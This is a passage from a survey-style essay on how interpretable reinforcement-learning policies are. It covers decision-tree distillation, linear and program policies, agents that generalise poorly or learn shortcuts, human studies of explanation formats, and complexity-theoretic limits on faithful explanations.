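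In the two-dimensional case, lines drawn across the whole maze along every obstacle edge, plus two more through the goal, divide the maze into rectangles that are each entirely free or entirely blocked. From any point in a free rectangle, the agent can walk unhindered to any of that rectangle's corners. Mansour and colleagues prove that some shortest route to the goal always passes through one of these corners and then from corner to corner. The tree therefore only has to find the agent's rectangle and compare four totals, each the distance to a corner plus the known distance from there to the goal.

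Finding the rectangle is fast because each test can halve the remaining possibilities. With 1,000 obstacles there are 2,002 columns and 2,002 rows, so 11 tests find the column and 11 more find the row. Three comparisons then pick the corner. A person could trace a single decision in a few minutes, but the complete tree has to distinguish about four million rectangles. Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues call their policy interpretable because it is a tree, without checking whether anyone could understand it. That objection seems fair for the policy as a whole, but less so for a single decision.

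The theorem's other weakness is the term 2^d, which comes from the number of corners of a box in d dimensions. A box has 4 corners in two dimensions and 8 in three, but more than a million in twenty, so the theorem is of little use for tasks with many independent variables. It doesn't show that such tasks need deep trees, because 2^d is only an upper bound. Mansour and colleagues say that nobody knows whether readable policies exist for Go, chess or Atari.

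Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained linear policies on tasks with more variables, a standard set in which simulated robots walk and run. They changed the weights at random and moved them in the directions that raised the reward. Training took about as few trials as the best methods of the time needed, and at least 15 times less computation. For the half-cheetah, such a policy has 17 × 6 = 102 weights, plus a few numbers to rescale the inputs, whereas the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted had 9,757 nodes. A linear formula can produce a smoothly varying force directly, but a tree has to approximate it in small steps. Because the size of a policy depends on its form as well as the task, neither number is a definitive measure of how complex running is.

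Linear policies might also succeed because the benchmark is easier than it looks. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests that these tasks reward exploiting approximations in the simulator more than learning a reasonable way to walk. If so, the 102 weights are enough for the simulated half-cheetah but might not be enough for a real machine.

Programs are another compact form of policy. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) describes readable Python programs, written and revised by a language model, that were competitive with deep reinforcement learning on Atari games. In *Code to Control* (2026), programs produced in a similar way beat PPO on all six Atari games tested when PPO trained for 100,000 steps, and on three when it trained for many more. The 100,000-step comparison favors the programs, because Atari agents commonly train for tens of millions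 of steps. Still, the results weaken the inference that only networks can play a game well because only networks have done so.

### Pruned trees and games with many actions

Distillation often produces trees with redundant branches. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) remove these branches after distillation. They first distilled networks for ten tasks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Their most successful pruning method runs the tree, counts how often it uses each node, deletes a batch of the least-used nodes and runs the tree again. If the reward falls too far, the method restores the batch and tries smaller ones. This check is needed because a rarely used branch may prevent a crash.

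Before pruning, the trees compared with their networks as follows on five of the tasks:

| Task | Network's average reward | Tree's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander, continuous thrust | 262 | 236 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |

On the two running tasks, reward fell by about half, and Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few. The tree for the lander with continuous thrust could be much smaller. Its reward fell to 138 at 116 leaves but rose again to 206 at 32, just above the usual threshold of 200 for solving the task. The 206 may be partly luck, because the trees with 31 and 33 leaves scored 168 and 194, and rewards varied widely between landings. A tree of about 30 leaves probably lands the craft most of the time, but less reliably than the original policy.

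Trees for harder problems can stay large. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes a team of agents that each receive 50 input features. The tree for one agent had about 1,800 tests at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. Tracing one decision takes at most 15 or 20 tests, but few people would read thousands of tests to learn how the agent behaves overall.

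Games with images and many actions need an extra step, because the raw input has no variables that a tree could usefully test. An earlier method, SILVER, avoided this problem by handling only small tasks. It computed how much each state variable contributed to the agent's choice (its Shapley value), grouped states with similar contributions, and fitted a formula to the boundary between the groups. A boundary is enough to separate two actions, but with nine, a point may lie near several groups, so its position no longer shows which action the agent would take. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) solved this by labeling each boundary point with the trained network's action. In Ms. Pac-Man, there were 36 such points, one for each pair of the nine actions.

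ReShap drops the boundary points and fits the surrogate to every state the agent visited in 1,000 games. It uses the Shapley values only to describe the policy, not to fit the surrogate. With agents trained by PPO and DQN, the trees matched the networks almost exactly on Ms. Pac-Man. On RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, they earned 103% and 99% of the networks' reward. A linear formula that outputs an action number earned almost nothing on RoadRunner, which is unsurprising because the actions are numbered arbitrarily.

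The corridor problem appeared in practice on LunarLander. A tree agreed with the DQN agent in 78% of states and earned 46% of the agent's reward, while logistic regression, which computes a score for each action, agreed in only 73% of states and earned 198%. The 198% also reflects a weakness in the DQN agent, which even a rough copy could easily outperform.

These results show that a tree can replace the last part of an Atari network, but not that the policy has become readable. The trees test 16 unnamed features that a neural network computes from the screen. In one branch for Ms. Pac-Man, the agent takes action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. On LunarLander, where the inputs are physical quantities, a comparable branch fires the main engine if the craft is falling and not turning anticlockwise. Qian and colleagues also print their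 trees cut to a depth of three, but the scores are for the full trees and don't measure how well people can follow even the short versions.

### The Amidar agent

All of these methods depend on the network having learned something worth extracting, but the Amidar agent of Druce and colleagues had only memorised its moves. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) report the detailed experiments in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They rebuilt the game so that they could change one thing at a time.

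The rebuilt board has 88 line segments for the player to cover. When Witty and colleagues marked one segment as covered before the game began, the agent's reward fell about tenfold, although it had slightly less to do. After changes of this kind, or when the player started in a different place, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without completing a single segment. It also consistently overestimated how much reward it would earn from unfamiliar positions.

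The changed games were not much harder. New agents trained with some segments already covered earned 77% of the original agent's normal reward, and agents trained with varied starting places earned 90%. The original agent more likely did poorly because its training games were so alike. Every game started from the same position, and the enemies moved on a fixed schedule, so a fixed list of moves could in principle have earned the full score. When Witty and colleagues began each training game with 50 random moves, the agent's reward in the changed games nearly doubled. Smaller networks also handled the changes somewhat better, while longer training made the agent slightly worse at handling them.

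A policy's complexity may not reflect how hard its task is. A decision tree distilled from the Amidar agent, even a perfect copy, would have to store the agent's memorised choices and would contain no general rule. Its size would depend on how many choices the agent had memorised, regardless of how difficult Amidar is.

Other agents learn the wrong rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes Pong agents that judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which moves up and down with the ball. These agents play worse if the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent, although this should make no difference. The team made similar changes to 15 games and tested both people and agents. People improved on 13 of the games, while even the most robust type of deep agent lost more than half its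 performance on 10. The team chose changes they already knew to trouble most agents, so the figures overstate how often an arbitrary change would do so. Agents based on decision trees usually lost less, but they also did badly after many changes to the rules of play.

"Follow the opponent's paddle" is a much shorter policy than anything the Amidar agent learned, and an operator would benefit from knowing about it. But an agent can play Pong well without it. The Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues had only the ball and the agent's own paddle as inputs, so it could not copy the opponent's movements, but it still won every point.

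## What it means to understand a policy, and how much people can follow

The premise that more complex models are harder to understand is vague about what understanding is. At least four different abilities go by that name:

1. Tracing: working out the policy's next action by hand from its tests or formulas.
2. Predicting: knowing what the agent will do next without that calculation.
3. Describing the strategy: stating what the agent generally does, and in response to what.
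4. Foreseeing failure: knowing in which situations the agent will do badly.

People can have one of these abilities and lack another. Qian and Zhao distilled a Ms. Pac-Man agent into a decision tree. In one branch, the agent takes action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. Anyone who can compare two numbers can trace this decision. But the features have no names, so the reader learns nothing about ghosts or pellets and could not describe the agent's strategy.

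The Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle are the opposite case. Someone who knows they do this can describe an important part of their strategy and predict that they will have trouble against an opponent who stands still, but could not calculate any of the network's outputs.

Someone who regularly watched the Amidar agent play could probably have predicted its turns into side streets, but would have mistaken them for attempts to escape and would not have foreseen its failures on a changed board. In the circuit-value task, a person can trace and describe the best policy but can't easily tell whether a run will earn any reward.

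Operators depend mostly on predicting the agent and foreseeing its failures.

### Mental models

When people predict a system's behavior without calculating it, they rely on a mental model, their own working picture of how the system behaves. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) describes the role of an explanation as removing the differences between this picture and the system's actual policy. A mental model doesn't have to resemble the policy's code. For example, the supervisor of a driving agent may only need to know, on most days, that it brakes late.

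People also bring their own mental models, which makes understanding hard to measure. A participant who correctly predicts that a self-driving car will slow down behind a truck may have learned this from the explanation or may already know how cars are driven. Researchers can account for this by measuring predictions before and after the explanation, as Tambwekar and Gombolay did, or by inventing a world that participants know nothing about.

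### Two senses of simulatability

Tracing is the ability closest to simulatability. The usual starting point for simulatability is Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton's standard is that a person should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. He notes that simulatability can refer to the work needed for one output or to the total size of the model. The proxies Kohler and colleagues used, decision time and size in bytes, correspond to these two senses.

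The senses can rank the same policies in opposite orders. A full decision tree of depth 12 contains 4,095 tests but needs only 12 comparisons per decision, whereas in a network nearly every weight takes part in every decision. Compare that tree with a small network, and the two half-cheetah policies from the previous section with each other:

| Policy | Reading all of it | Tracing one decision |
|---|---|---|
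| Full tree of depth 12 | 4,095 tests | 12 comparisons |
| Network with 4 inputs, 8 hidden units and 2 outputs | 58 numbers | 48 multiplications, plus additions |
| Half-cheetah tree | 4,878 tests | about 13 comparisons, if the tree is balanced |
| Half-cheetah linear policy | 102 weights | 102 multiplications, plus additions |

Lipton concludes that no kind of model is interpretable merely because of its form, and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. This is right as far as reading goes, but someone can read all 58 numbers without knowing what the network does. The effect of each weight depends on the others, so a reader has to combine them to learn anything about the behaviour. Reading the whole policy is at best a step towards describing its strategy.

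Neither sense is enough for an engineer to decide which kind of size to reduce. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that nobody would find a tree of 5,000 nodes as easy to interpret as one of 5 nodes, but that it is unclear whether cutting nodes or shortening the average path matters more. Experiments with people are needed to find out which does.

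Another problem with counting parts is that what counts as one part depends on the reader. Lage and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory at once. The string CIAFBINSA has nine letters, but it is only three items for someone who recognises CIA, FBI and NSA. Likewise, a policy with a fixed size in bytes may be short for an expert and long for a beginner.

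### Recipes for aliens

The most careful experiments on the size of explanations are in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), by a group at Harvard University and Google. The researchers told participants that a machine learning system had studied the food preferences of aliens. Each participant saw an alien's situation, a set of rules describing its preferences and a list of recommended ingredients, and had to say whether the recommendation was good. A parallel version replaced the foods with medicines and the situations with symptoms. Every question was about a different alien, so participants couldn't rely on common sense or earlier questions.

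The explanations were decision sets, which are lists of rules that each connect a condition to an outcome. A rule might state that on a rainy weekend the alien wants vegetables, or candy and spices. The researchers wrote the rules themselves instead of taking them from a trained model, which allowed them to change one property at a time:

- The number of lines was 2, 6 or 10, and the outcome of a rule had 2 or 5 terms.
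- The rules introduced between 1 and 5 new concepts. One line might define "windy" as coughing or checking the news, and a later line would then use "windy" as a condition. In other versions, the rules spelled out the full condition each time and left the concept unnamed.
- The conditions that mattered for the answer appeared in few or many of the lines.

Almost every increase in complexity made people slower to respond, but additional lines and new concepts slowed them much more than repeated conditions did. Narayanan and colleagues had expected people to respond faster when a concept was named than when a long condition was spelled out in full. Instead, participants seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple lines that each defined a concept for the next.

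Lage and colleagues also tested two tasks other than checking a recommendation. In one, participants had to produce a suitable recommendation themselves. In the other, they had to say whether changing one fact about the alien would change its satisfaction with the recommendation. New concepts again affected performance more than repetition did, and the pattern was similar across tasks and in both the food and the medicine versions. The questions in the two versions had exactly the same logical structure and differed only in the words, so their agreement suggests that the apparent stakes make little difference, but not that the result would hold for a policy that steers a robot.

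If the result does carry over, it matters for choosing a readable policy. A tree for Pong tests the position of the ball again and again, and this kind of repetition seems to add relatively little difficulty for readers. Intermediate variables seem to add more. The two hidden variables in the rent example were new concepts in this sense, and so is every hidden unit of a neural network. Narayanan and colleagues compare their named concepts to labels for the nodes of a complex model, but most hidden units have no label.

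The experiments probably overstate the difficulty of new concepts for someone who works with the same system every day. The participants had to learn "windy" for one alien and then forget it, while an operator could learn a concept once and use it for years. Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and colleagues (2016) in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made a program faster to simulate. Concepts may therefore be difficult mainly while they are new, or when they don't match anything the reader knows.

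A slower answer also isn't necessarily worse. Without a deadline, a careful reader can make up for a longer explanation by spending more time on it, and the clearest finding of Narayanan and colleagues is about time. The delay may only inconvenience a developer checking a policy at a desk. But an operator with five seconds to decide whether to intervene can't take longer to get the answer right, so a policy that takes 30 seconds to trace is useless at that moment, even if every reader would eventually trace it correctly.

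### Larger models that people find easier

Larger models are sometimes easier to understand, as Lage and colleagues note, citing two studies. They also cite Kulesza and colleagues (2013), who varied how complete the explanations of a recommendation system were and found that completeness was important for building accurate mental models. The same is plausible for policies. A driver may find "brake if the car ahead is close" harder to remember than a longer rule that also mentions speed, because the longer rule makes more sense.

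The best form also seems to vary by task. In the studies that Lage and colleagues review, people preferred decision trees to tables for games, but for credit scoring they preferred decision tables and answered more accurately with them. Another study found that people prefer trees whose tests each involve a single variable, which counts against the "oblique" trees in the experiment by Kohler and colleagues.

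### One driving policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay presented a single policy for a car on a three-lane highway in four ways: as a decision tree, as a paragraph of text generated from the tree, as a simplified and indented version of that text, and as a program made of if-else statements. All four described the same policy completely and correctly, so any difference between them had to come from the presentation rather than the policy's complexity.

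The 231 participants, recruited online, each saw only one format. They first watched a one-minute video of the car, which ended either with a crash or at a finish line. Then they watched four eight-second clips. After each clip, they predicted the car's next few actions from five options and rated their confidence. Finally, they repeated the four predictions with the explanation in front of them.

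The main score combines correctness with confidence:

score = Σ c(after) · δ(after) − Σ c(before) · δ(before).

Each sum runs over the four questions. The value of δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence, from 0.2 for "not confident at all" to 1 for "extremely confident". Suppose a participant first gets all four predictions wrong, each with a confidence of 0.6, for a sum of −2.4. With the explanation, the participant gets three right with a confidence of 0.8 each and one wrong with a confidence of 0.4, for a sum of 2.0. The score is then 2.0 − (−2.4) = 4.4, out of a possible 8.

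On this score, readers of the tree did better than readers of the simplified text by about 2.5 points, and readers of the program by about 1.4. A weakness of the score is that a participant who had every answer right from the start could still gain 1.6 points by becoming extremely instead of moderately confident. The number of correct answers is easier to interpret, and it also favoured the tree. Although the information was identical, tree readers with the explanation available got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than readers of the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than readers of the original text, after adjustment for differences such as earlier performance.

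Participants' opinions of the formats did not match how well the formats helped them predict the car's behavior. They rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and they found the program harder to use than the other three formats. Simplifying the text evidently made it more pleasant, but there is no sign that it improved prediction. A developer who chose the format users liked would have picked one of the worst for prediction.

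Experience with computer science also significantly affected how people perceived or used the explanations. So did having watched the car crash, even though the same policy produced both videos. Education level affected how useful and how easy to use participants found the explanation. These results are a reason not to assume a standard reader, but they are weak evidence about which format suits whom, because only 46 participants reported any experience with computer science, or about a dozen per format.

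The policy was also easy to explain. It came from a collection of 200 driving policies that people, not reinforcement learning, had produced for an earlier study. Although it was the largest in the collection, it had a depth of three and only seven tests. The study shows that presentation can matter a great deal for a small, sensible policy. A learned policy with thousands of tests is unlikely to be readable as a whole in any format.

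Size in bytes and similar measures look like weaker stand-ins for human understanding after this experiment. The tree and the two texts had the same content, and a text can easily be as short as the tree's code. Such measures can show that a policy is far too big to read, but they can't replace a test with readers when the candidates are all fairly small.

### Tracing the Ms. Pac-Man tree

Two studies asked people to read decision trees distilled from agents trained by reinforcement learning. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with prior training in reinforcement learning. Qian and colleagues recruited 50 people for the ReShap study and recorded their education and their experience in the field. In both studies, participants received a tree for Ms. Pac-Man and the feature values of four game states, and had to work out the action for each state. The researchers recorded the answers and the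 time taken, and asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

One question in the ReShap study gave the values 6,187.522 for feature 2, 765.015 for feature 4 and 6,892.513 for feature 12. All three are below the thresholds in Qian and Zhao's tree, described above, so the answer is action 7. But the ReShap study's own tree starts with feature 13 and has thresholds such as 0.81 and 20.08, so values in the thousands don't fit it. The 50 participants may therefore have worked with Qian and Zhao's tree, and it is unclear how far the two studies are independent.

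Even perfect answers would show only that people can trace a few numerical comparisons. Both studies tested a single tree for a single game. Without a second tree of a different size or form, they can't show whether complexity matters. They also can't show that the tree improved anyone's understanding of the agent, because no group tried to predict its actions without the tree.

The trust ratings are hard to interpret for a similar reason. A participant who correctly finds "action 7" knows that the tree is easy to apply, but not whether action 7 is a good move. Participants also watched clips of agents playing under the original policy and under the readable one, so a high rating might reflect good play in the clips more than anything they had read.

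Qian and colleagues tried to make the trees more meaningful by having a language model put each decision into words. They instructed it to give a reason in terms of the game, but the printed example lists which features were above or below their thresholds. It also describes the situation as highly certain, since 99.7% of the recorded states that reached the same leaf led to action 7. This is accurate but only repeats the trace in sentences. The language model had no information about what feature 13 stood for, and they name the features' missing meaning as a limitation of their method.

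### Noticing mistakes

Being able to predict a model can conflict with being able to notice its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), in which people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight inputs, and participants saw either its complete formula or only its output. Lage and colleagues report, from an early version of the work, that longer explanations and hidden formulas made the model's output harder to predict accurately, even after people had seen many examples. People predicted the output best when they could see a formula with only two inputs.

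This supports the premise and shows that complexity can cause errors as well as delay. But participants who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes than those who saw only its output. The researchers suspected information overload, because people busy with a formula may pay less attention to whether the apartment is unusual. Seeing the formula also did not lead people to follow the model's predictions more closely.

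A price model makes each estimate separately, so the result may not transfer directly to an agent that acts over many steps. The driving study came closer to that situation, since one of its answer options was that the car would keep its speed and crash into the vehicle ahead. To choose it correctly, participants had to recognise that a policy they had just read would fail. In the Ms. Pac-Man studies, participants were asked for the agent's next action but never whether it was about to lose.

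## Why a short explanation of a complex model is incomplete

Two mathematical results limit how accurately a short explanation can describe a policy that is too large to read. Both rely on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

A one-line program can print "ab" a million times, which makes a string of two million letters. A program that prints two million random letters almost certainly has to contain them in some form. A program that describes a policy must take any state as input and output the policy's action in that state. The choice of programming language matters little in principle, because a program in one language runs in another once someone adds a translator. The shortest programs for a policy in two languages therefore differ in length by at most the length of a translator, which is the same for every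 policy.

Writing a short program for a policy shows that its Kolmogorov complexity is low. Showing that the complexity is high is much harder, and no general method can calculate it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites Gregory Chaitin's theorem that, within a given system of axioms, nobody can prove that any specific string has a complexity above a certain limit. This limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. The weights of a large network take up billions of bits, but nobody can prove that the network is anywhere near that complex.

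### The complexity gap theorem

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that takes the same inputs as the model and approximates its outputs. One example is a decision tree distilled from a network. Rao proves that if the explanation's Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the two give different outputs for at least one input.

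Suppose f and g agreed on every input. They would then be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) would therefore be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that K(g) is smaller.

The proof doesn't depend on how the model works or what form the explanation takes, so it also covers methods that nobody has invented yet. But it nearly restates the definition, and we learn little from it about any particular network. For example, the A2C agent that took the same action on every recorded step of Ms. Pac-Man had a full-sized network, but one line of code reproduces everything it did in those games.

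AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, is a less trivial example. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of the game and the training algorithm are simple to describe, although the trained network is large and plays better than any human. A program that contains the rules, the training code and the starting value for the random numbers could repeat the training run and then play exactly as the network does. K(f) is at most the length of this program, which is far shorter than a list of the weights. The same holds for any agent trained in a simulator, if the program also includes the simulator's code.

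By this standard, the training code is a short and completely faithful explanation of AlphaZero, but an operator could not use it. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, while people need an explanation they can apply in seconds or minutes, so the theorem understates the difficulty for human readers. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which is the length of the model that gives the shortest total description of some data, considering only models that run within a set time. They argue that for an observer with limited time, computation can create information, so a trained network can contain more information than the code that trained it.

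### Counting policies

Suppose an agent observes 20 yes-or-no features and chooses between two actions. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible states. A policy assigns one of the two actions to each state, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible policies, a number with 315,653 digits.

There are only 2^1001 − 1 programs of at most 1,000 bits, or about 140 characters of text. Each computes at most one policy, so explanations this short can exactly match fewer than one policy in 2^1,047,575. A plain list of the actions for all states takes 131,072 bytes, and even explanations of up to 100,000 bytes can exactly match fewer than one policy in 2^248,575.

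Accepting an approximate match doesn't help for most of these policies. Rao considers a policy that picks its action for each state by coin toss. Any fixed explanation matches this policy in about half the states by chance, and there are too few short explanations for any of them to be likely to do much better. With 20 features, the calculation shows that for nearly every policy, no explanation of 1,000 bits is right in even 52% of the states.

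Rao also makes a stronger claim, that every explanation even slightly shorter than the full list is wrong in at least a quarter of the states. The proof supports this only for explanations up to about 18% of the list's length, and the claim is false for much longer ones. For example, an explanation could list the correct action for 60% of the states and give the rest whichever action is more common among them, and it would be wrong in at most 20% of all states.

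The more important weakness of the count is that trained policies are not a random sample of all possible policies. A policy that has learned something useful usually treats similar states alike, which is why a tree of 127 nodes could play Pong almost perfectly. For models whose output changes smoothly with the input, Rao's general recipe is to divide the input space into small boxes and state one output for each. Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1, the outputs at two points never differ by more than the distance between them, and the explanation may be off by 0.1. Then 64 boxes are enough for two inputs, but the recipe needs about a trillion for ten.

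These numbers are upper limits, because the recipe has to work for every smooth function, including very irregular ones. Most of the boxes may also be irrelevant, since an agent encounters only some of the theoretically possible states. In Rao's example, the data have 1,000 dimensions but lie close to a surface with ten, so the number of boxes grows with the tenth power of the required precision instead of the thousandth.

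### Four conditions that conflict

The complexity gap theorem has nothing to do with how well the model performs. The Amidar agent had a complicated policy that failed as soon as the board changed, and some very good policies are simple. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, include performance and prove that four conditions cannot all hold at once:

1. The system operates in a complex environment.
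2. It performs well.
3. Its explanation is interpretable.
4. The explanation is completely faithful.

They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the system's probability for every possible output, to any precision. A serial number unique to the system would not qualify, because nobody could calculate those probabilities from it.

Suzuki and Wang argue that, however interpretability is defined, an interpretable explanation has to be short enough for a person to read. Proving that no short explanation exists is therefore enough to show that no interpretable one does. Someone who read 238 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 4 billion bits in a year. A network with 7 billion weights, stored at only four bits each, would take that person seven years to read. The record for memorising π is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

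Suzuki and Wang argue that their result also covers long explanations that are easy to follow because they are repetitive. A repetitive text always has a short equivalent, such as "write 01 a million times". This argument works only because shortness is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be understandable. AlphaZero's training code, for example, is short but doesn't help anyone predict AlphaZero's next move.

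For an input x and the correct output y, their inequality is

−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c.

In words, the system's error plus the length of the explanation cannot be much smaller than the complexity of the correct output. With logarithms to base 2, the terms are as follows:

- Q(y | x) is the probability that the system gives the correct output. The term −log Q(y | x) is 0 if the system is certain to give it and 3 if the probability is 1/8.
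- |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the largest number of bits needed for one character. For plain English text, L is 7.
- 2 log(L|e| + 1) is a small correction, about 27 bits for an explanation of 10,000 bits.
- C(y | x) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x.
- c is a negative constant. It depends on the programming language and the rule for interpreting explanations, but not on the system, the input or the output.

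The proof turns the explanation into a program. Because the explanation is completely faithful, a computer can use it to calculate the probability of every output. A standard coding method gives likelier outputs shorter codes, so the code for y takes about −log Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and this code are together enough to produce y from x. Their combined length is therefore at least the length of the shortest program that does the same, apart from the correction and the constant.

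Averaging both sides over the inputs and correct outputs in the environment shows why the four conditions conflict. A complex environment makes the right side large, and good performance makes the first term small, so the explanation has to be long. Engineers can avoid this conflict by giving up some performance. If they deploy a distilled tree instead of the network, the tree is its own completely faithful explanation, although it may still be too long to read.

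### Single actions, long texts and whole plans

An Atari agent chooses one of at most 18 joystick actions. A program can pick any of them from a numbered list, so C(y | x) is at most log 18, or about 4.2 bits, plus a constant. One character of explanation takes 7 bits, so the inequality places practically no limit on explanations of a single step.

For longer outputs the limit rises, but never much above the length of the output, because a program can always contain the output and print it. A chat answer of 500 words has about 2,300 characters, or 16,000 bits. The inequality therefore cannot require an explanation of this answer to be much longer than the answer, and anyone who can read the answer can read an explanation of that length. Suzuki and Wang conclude that the rules for governing AI should assume that explanations are never completely faithful. They may well be right about language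 models, but their inequality does not prove this for a single answer of ordinary length.

The limit becomes serious when the output is very long, such as a detailed image or a plan with many steps. A plan of 10,000 joystick actions can have a complexity of up to about 42,000 bits, though far less if a simple rule generates the actions. The limit is also serious when one global explanation has to cover many inputs, because a long list of questions can count as one input and the list of answers as one output.

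Suppose a system gives out the phone numbers of a million subscribers, and the seven-digit numbers follow no pattern. An explanation of one answer can be tiny, because one number takes about 23 bits to store. A completely faithful explanation of the whole system has to include practically all of the roughly 23 million bits in the full list, which is about a hundred times as much information as the record holder for reciting π memorised.

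A complex output does not always require a long explanation. A series of 1,000 coin tosses typically has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but even the best possible system can give the correct series a probability of only 1 in 2^1000. The first term is then also 1,000, and the explanation can be "all series are equally likely". Suzuki and Wang note that their inequality would have no consequences for explanations if outputs were only as complex as they are unpredictable. They prove that complexity can exceed unpredictability by any amount, but their example is an artificial environment in which one complicated string is always the correct answer.

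Nobody can calculate how complex a real environment is in this sense. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that the environments of large AI systems are complex enough. Their reason is that computers generated text badly until large language models arrived. They also prove that a complex environment does not always require a complex system, since a system with a short explanation can perform almost as well as possible even when the exact rule behind the correct outputs is arbitrarily complex. Likewise, in the task with binary digits, always taking the same action earned most of the reward available to the best policy, which was enormously complex.

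### What an incomplete explanation loses

Rudin (2018) made an earlier, informal version of the argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that "explanations must be wrong", because if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, the original would already be interpretable. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, users cannot tell whether it is wrong in the case in front of them. Rudin concludes that users can trust neither the explanation nor the model, and that developers should use interpretable models for important decisions.

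Neither theorem implies an error rate of 10%. The complexity gap theorem guarantees only that the explanation is wrong on at least one input, and in the example with 20 features that input could be a state the agent never reaches. Treating an explanation as a rule with a list of exceptions gives a better estimate. This is a form of the minimum description length principle, which Finzi and colleagues review. The principle measures a description by the length of the model plus the length of whatever the model leaves unspecified.

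Naming one of the 1,048,576 states takes 20 bits, which is enough to correct one mistake because there are only two actions. The rule and its exceptions together describe the policy completely, so their combined length is at least K(f), apart from a small constant. If K(f) is 100,000 bits and the rule takes 1,000, the exceptions must take up at least 99,000 bits, so there must be at least 4,950 exceptions, or about 0.5% of the states. The calculation therefore allows for an explanation that is a hundred times shorter than the policy and right in 99.5% of states, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

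This also weakens Rao's conclusion that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, interpretable explanations and negligible error. The theorem rules out zero error, but an error in one state out of a million might well be negligible. Rao suggests that, for this reason, the requirements in Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contradict each other. They would if the article required completely faithful explanations, but a statement of a system's accuracy and known risks can be both short and correct.

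Sometimes an incomplete explanation seems to lose very little. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), predictors built from explanations of a black-box model scored close to the black box itself on the datasets tested. The black box scored 0.917 and an interpretable model fitted directly to the data scored 0.900, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This counts somewhat against Rudin's advice, but the difference is small. A high score also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, a limitation acknowledged in the study, because an explanation that misdescribes the model can still lead to accurate predictions.

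Average accuracy can be a misleading measure of an agent. In the corridor task of Bastani and colleagues, a policy that matched the expert everywhere except at the door earned no reward. An explanation that was wrong about only one state could mislead an operator just as badly if success depended on that state.

Readers also bring background knowledge, which can make an explanation much shorter. "The system looks up the name in the directory" is a complete explanation for someone who has the directory. Translating a description between two programming languages adds a fixed length that hardly matters for a huge policy, but in a three-sentence explanation for a person, most of the content may come from what the reader already knows. A driver who hears that a car "brakes like a cautious driver" can fill in many details. The complexity gap theorem still applies if one measures the model and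 the explanation relative to the same knowledge, so background knowledge lowers the limit without removing it. Readers can also fill in the wrong details, as when someone assumes that the Amidar agent turns into side streets to escape.

An operator usually needs only part of what a complete explanation would cover. Rao allows for this by defining requirements for a particular purpose, which specify which inputs matter, how much error is tolerable, and what form and length the explanation may have. For example, the supervisor of an indoor delivery robot doesn't need to know how the robot would behave in rain. If the relevant region of inputs is small enough, one number can describe a smooth model's output throughout it. Rao claims that explanations of larger regions also stay very short, but the proof doesn't count the space needed to store the different outputs within such a region.

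Suzuki and Wang likewise recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that are important for its use, so someone has to decide which parts those are. The one-sentence explanation of the phone system leaves out every number, which is fine for a person who wants to know how the system works but useless for someone checking whether a number is correct. Whoever explains a complex policy has to make the same kind of choice, often before knowing which situations the operator will face.

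## Explaining a single decision

A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as why a car braked at a certain moment. It covers only the current situation, so it can be far shorter than a complete explanation of a large policy. But a network may carry out millions of multiplications to choose one action, and a list of them would be useless to an operator. Every local method therefore reports only part of what led to the decision, such as the areas of the image that mattered, the rewards at stake or a change that would have led to a different action.

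### Saliency maps

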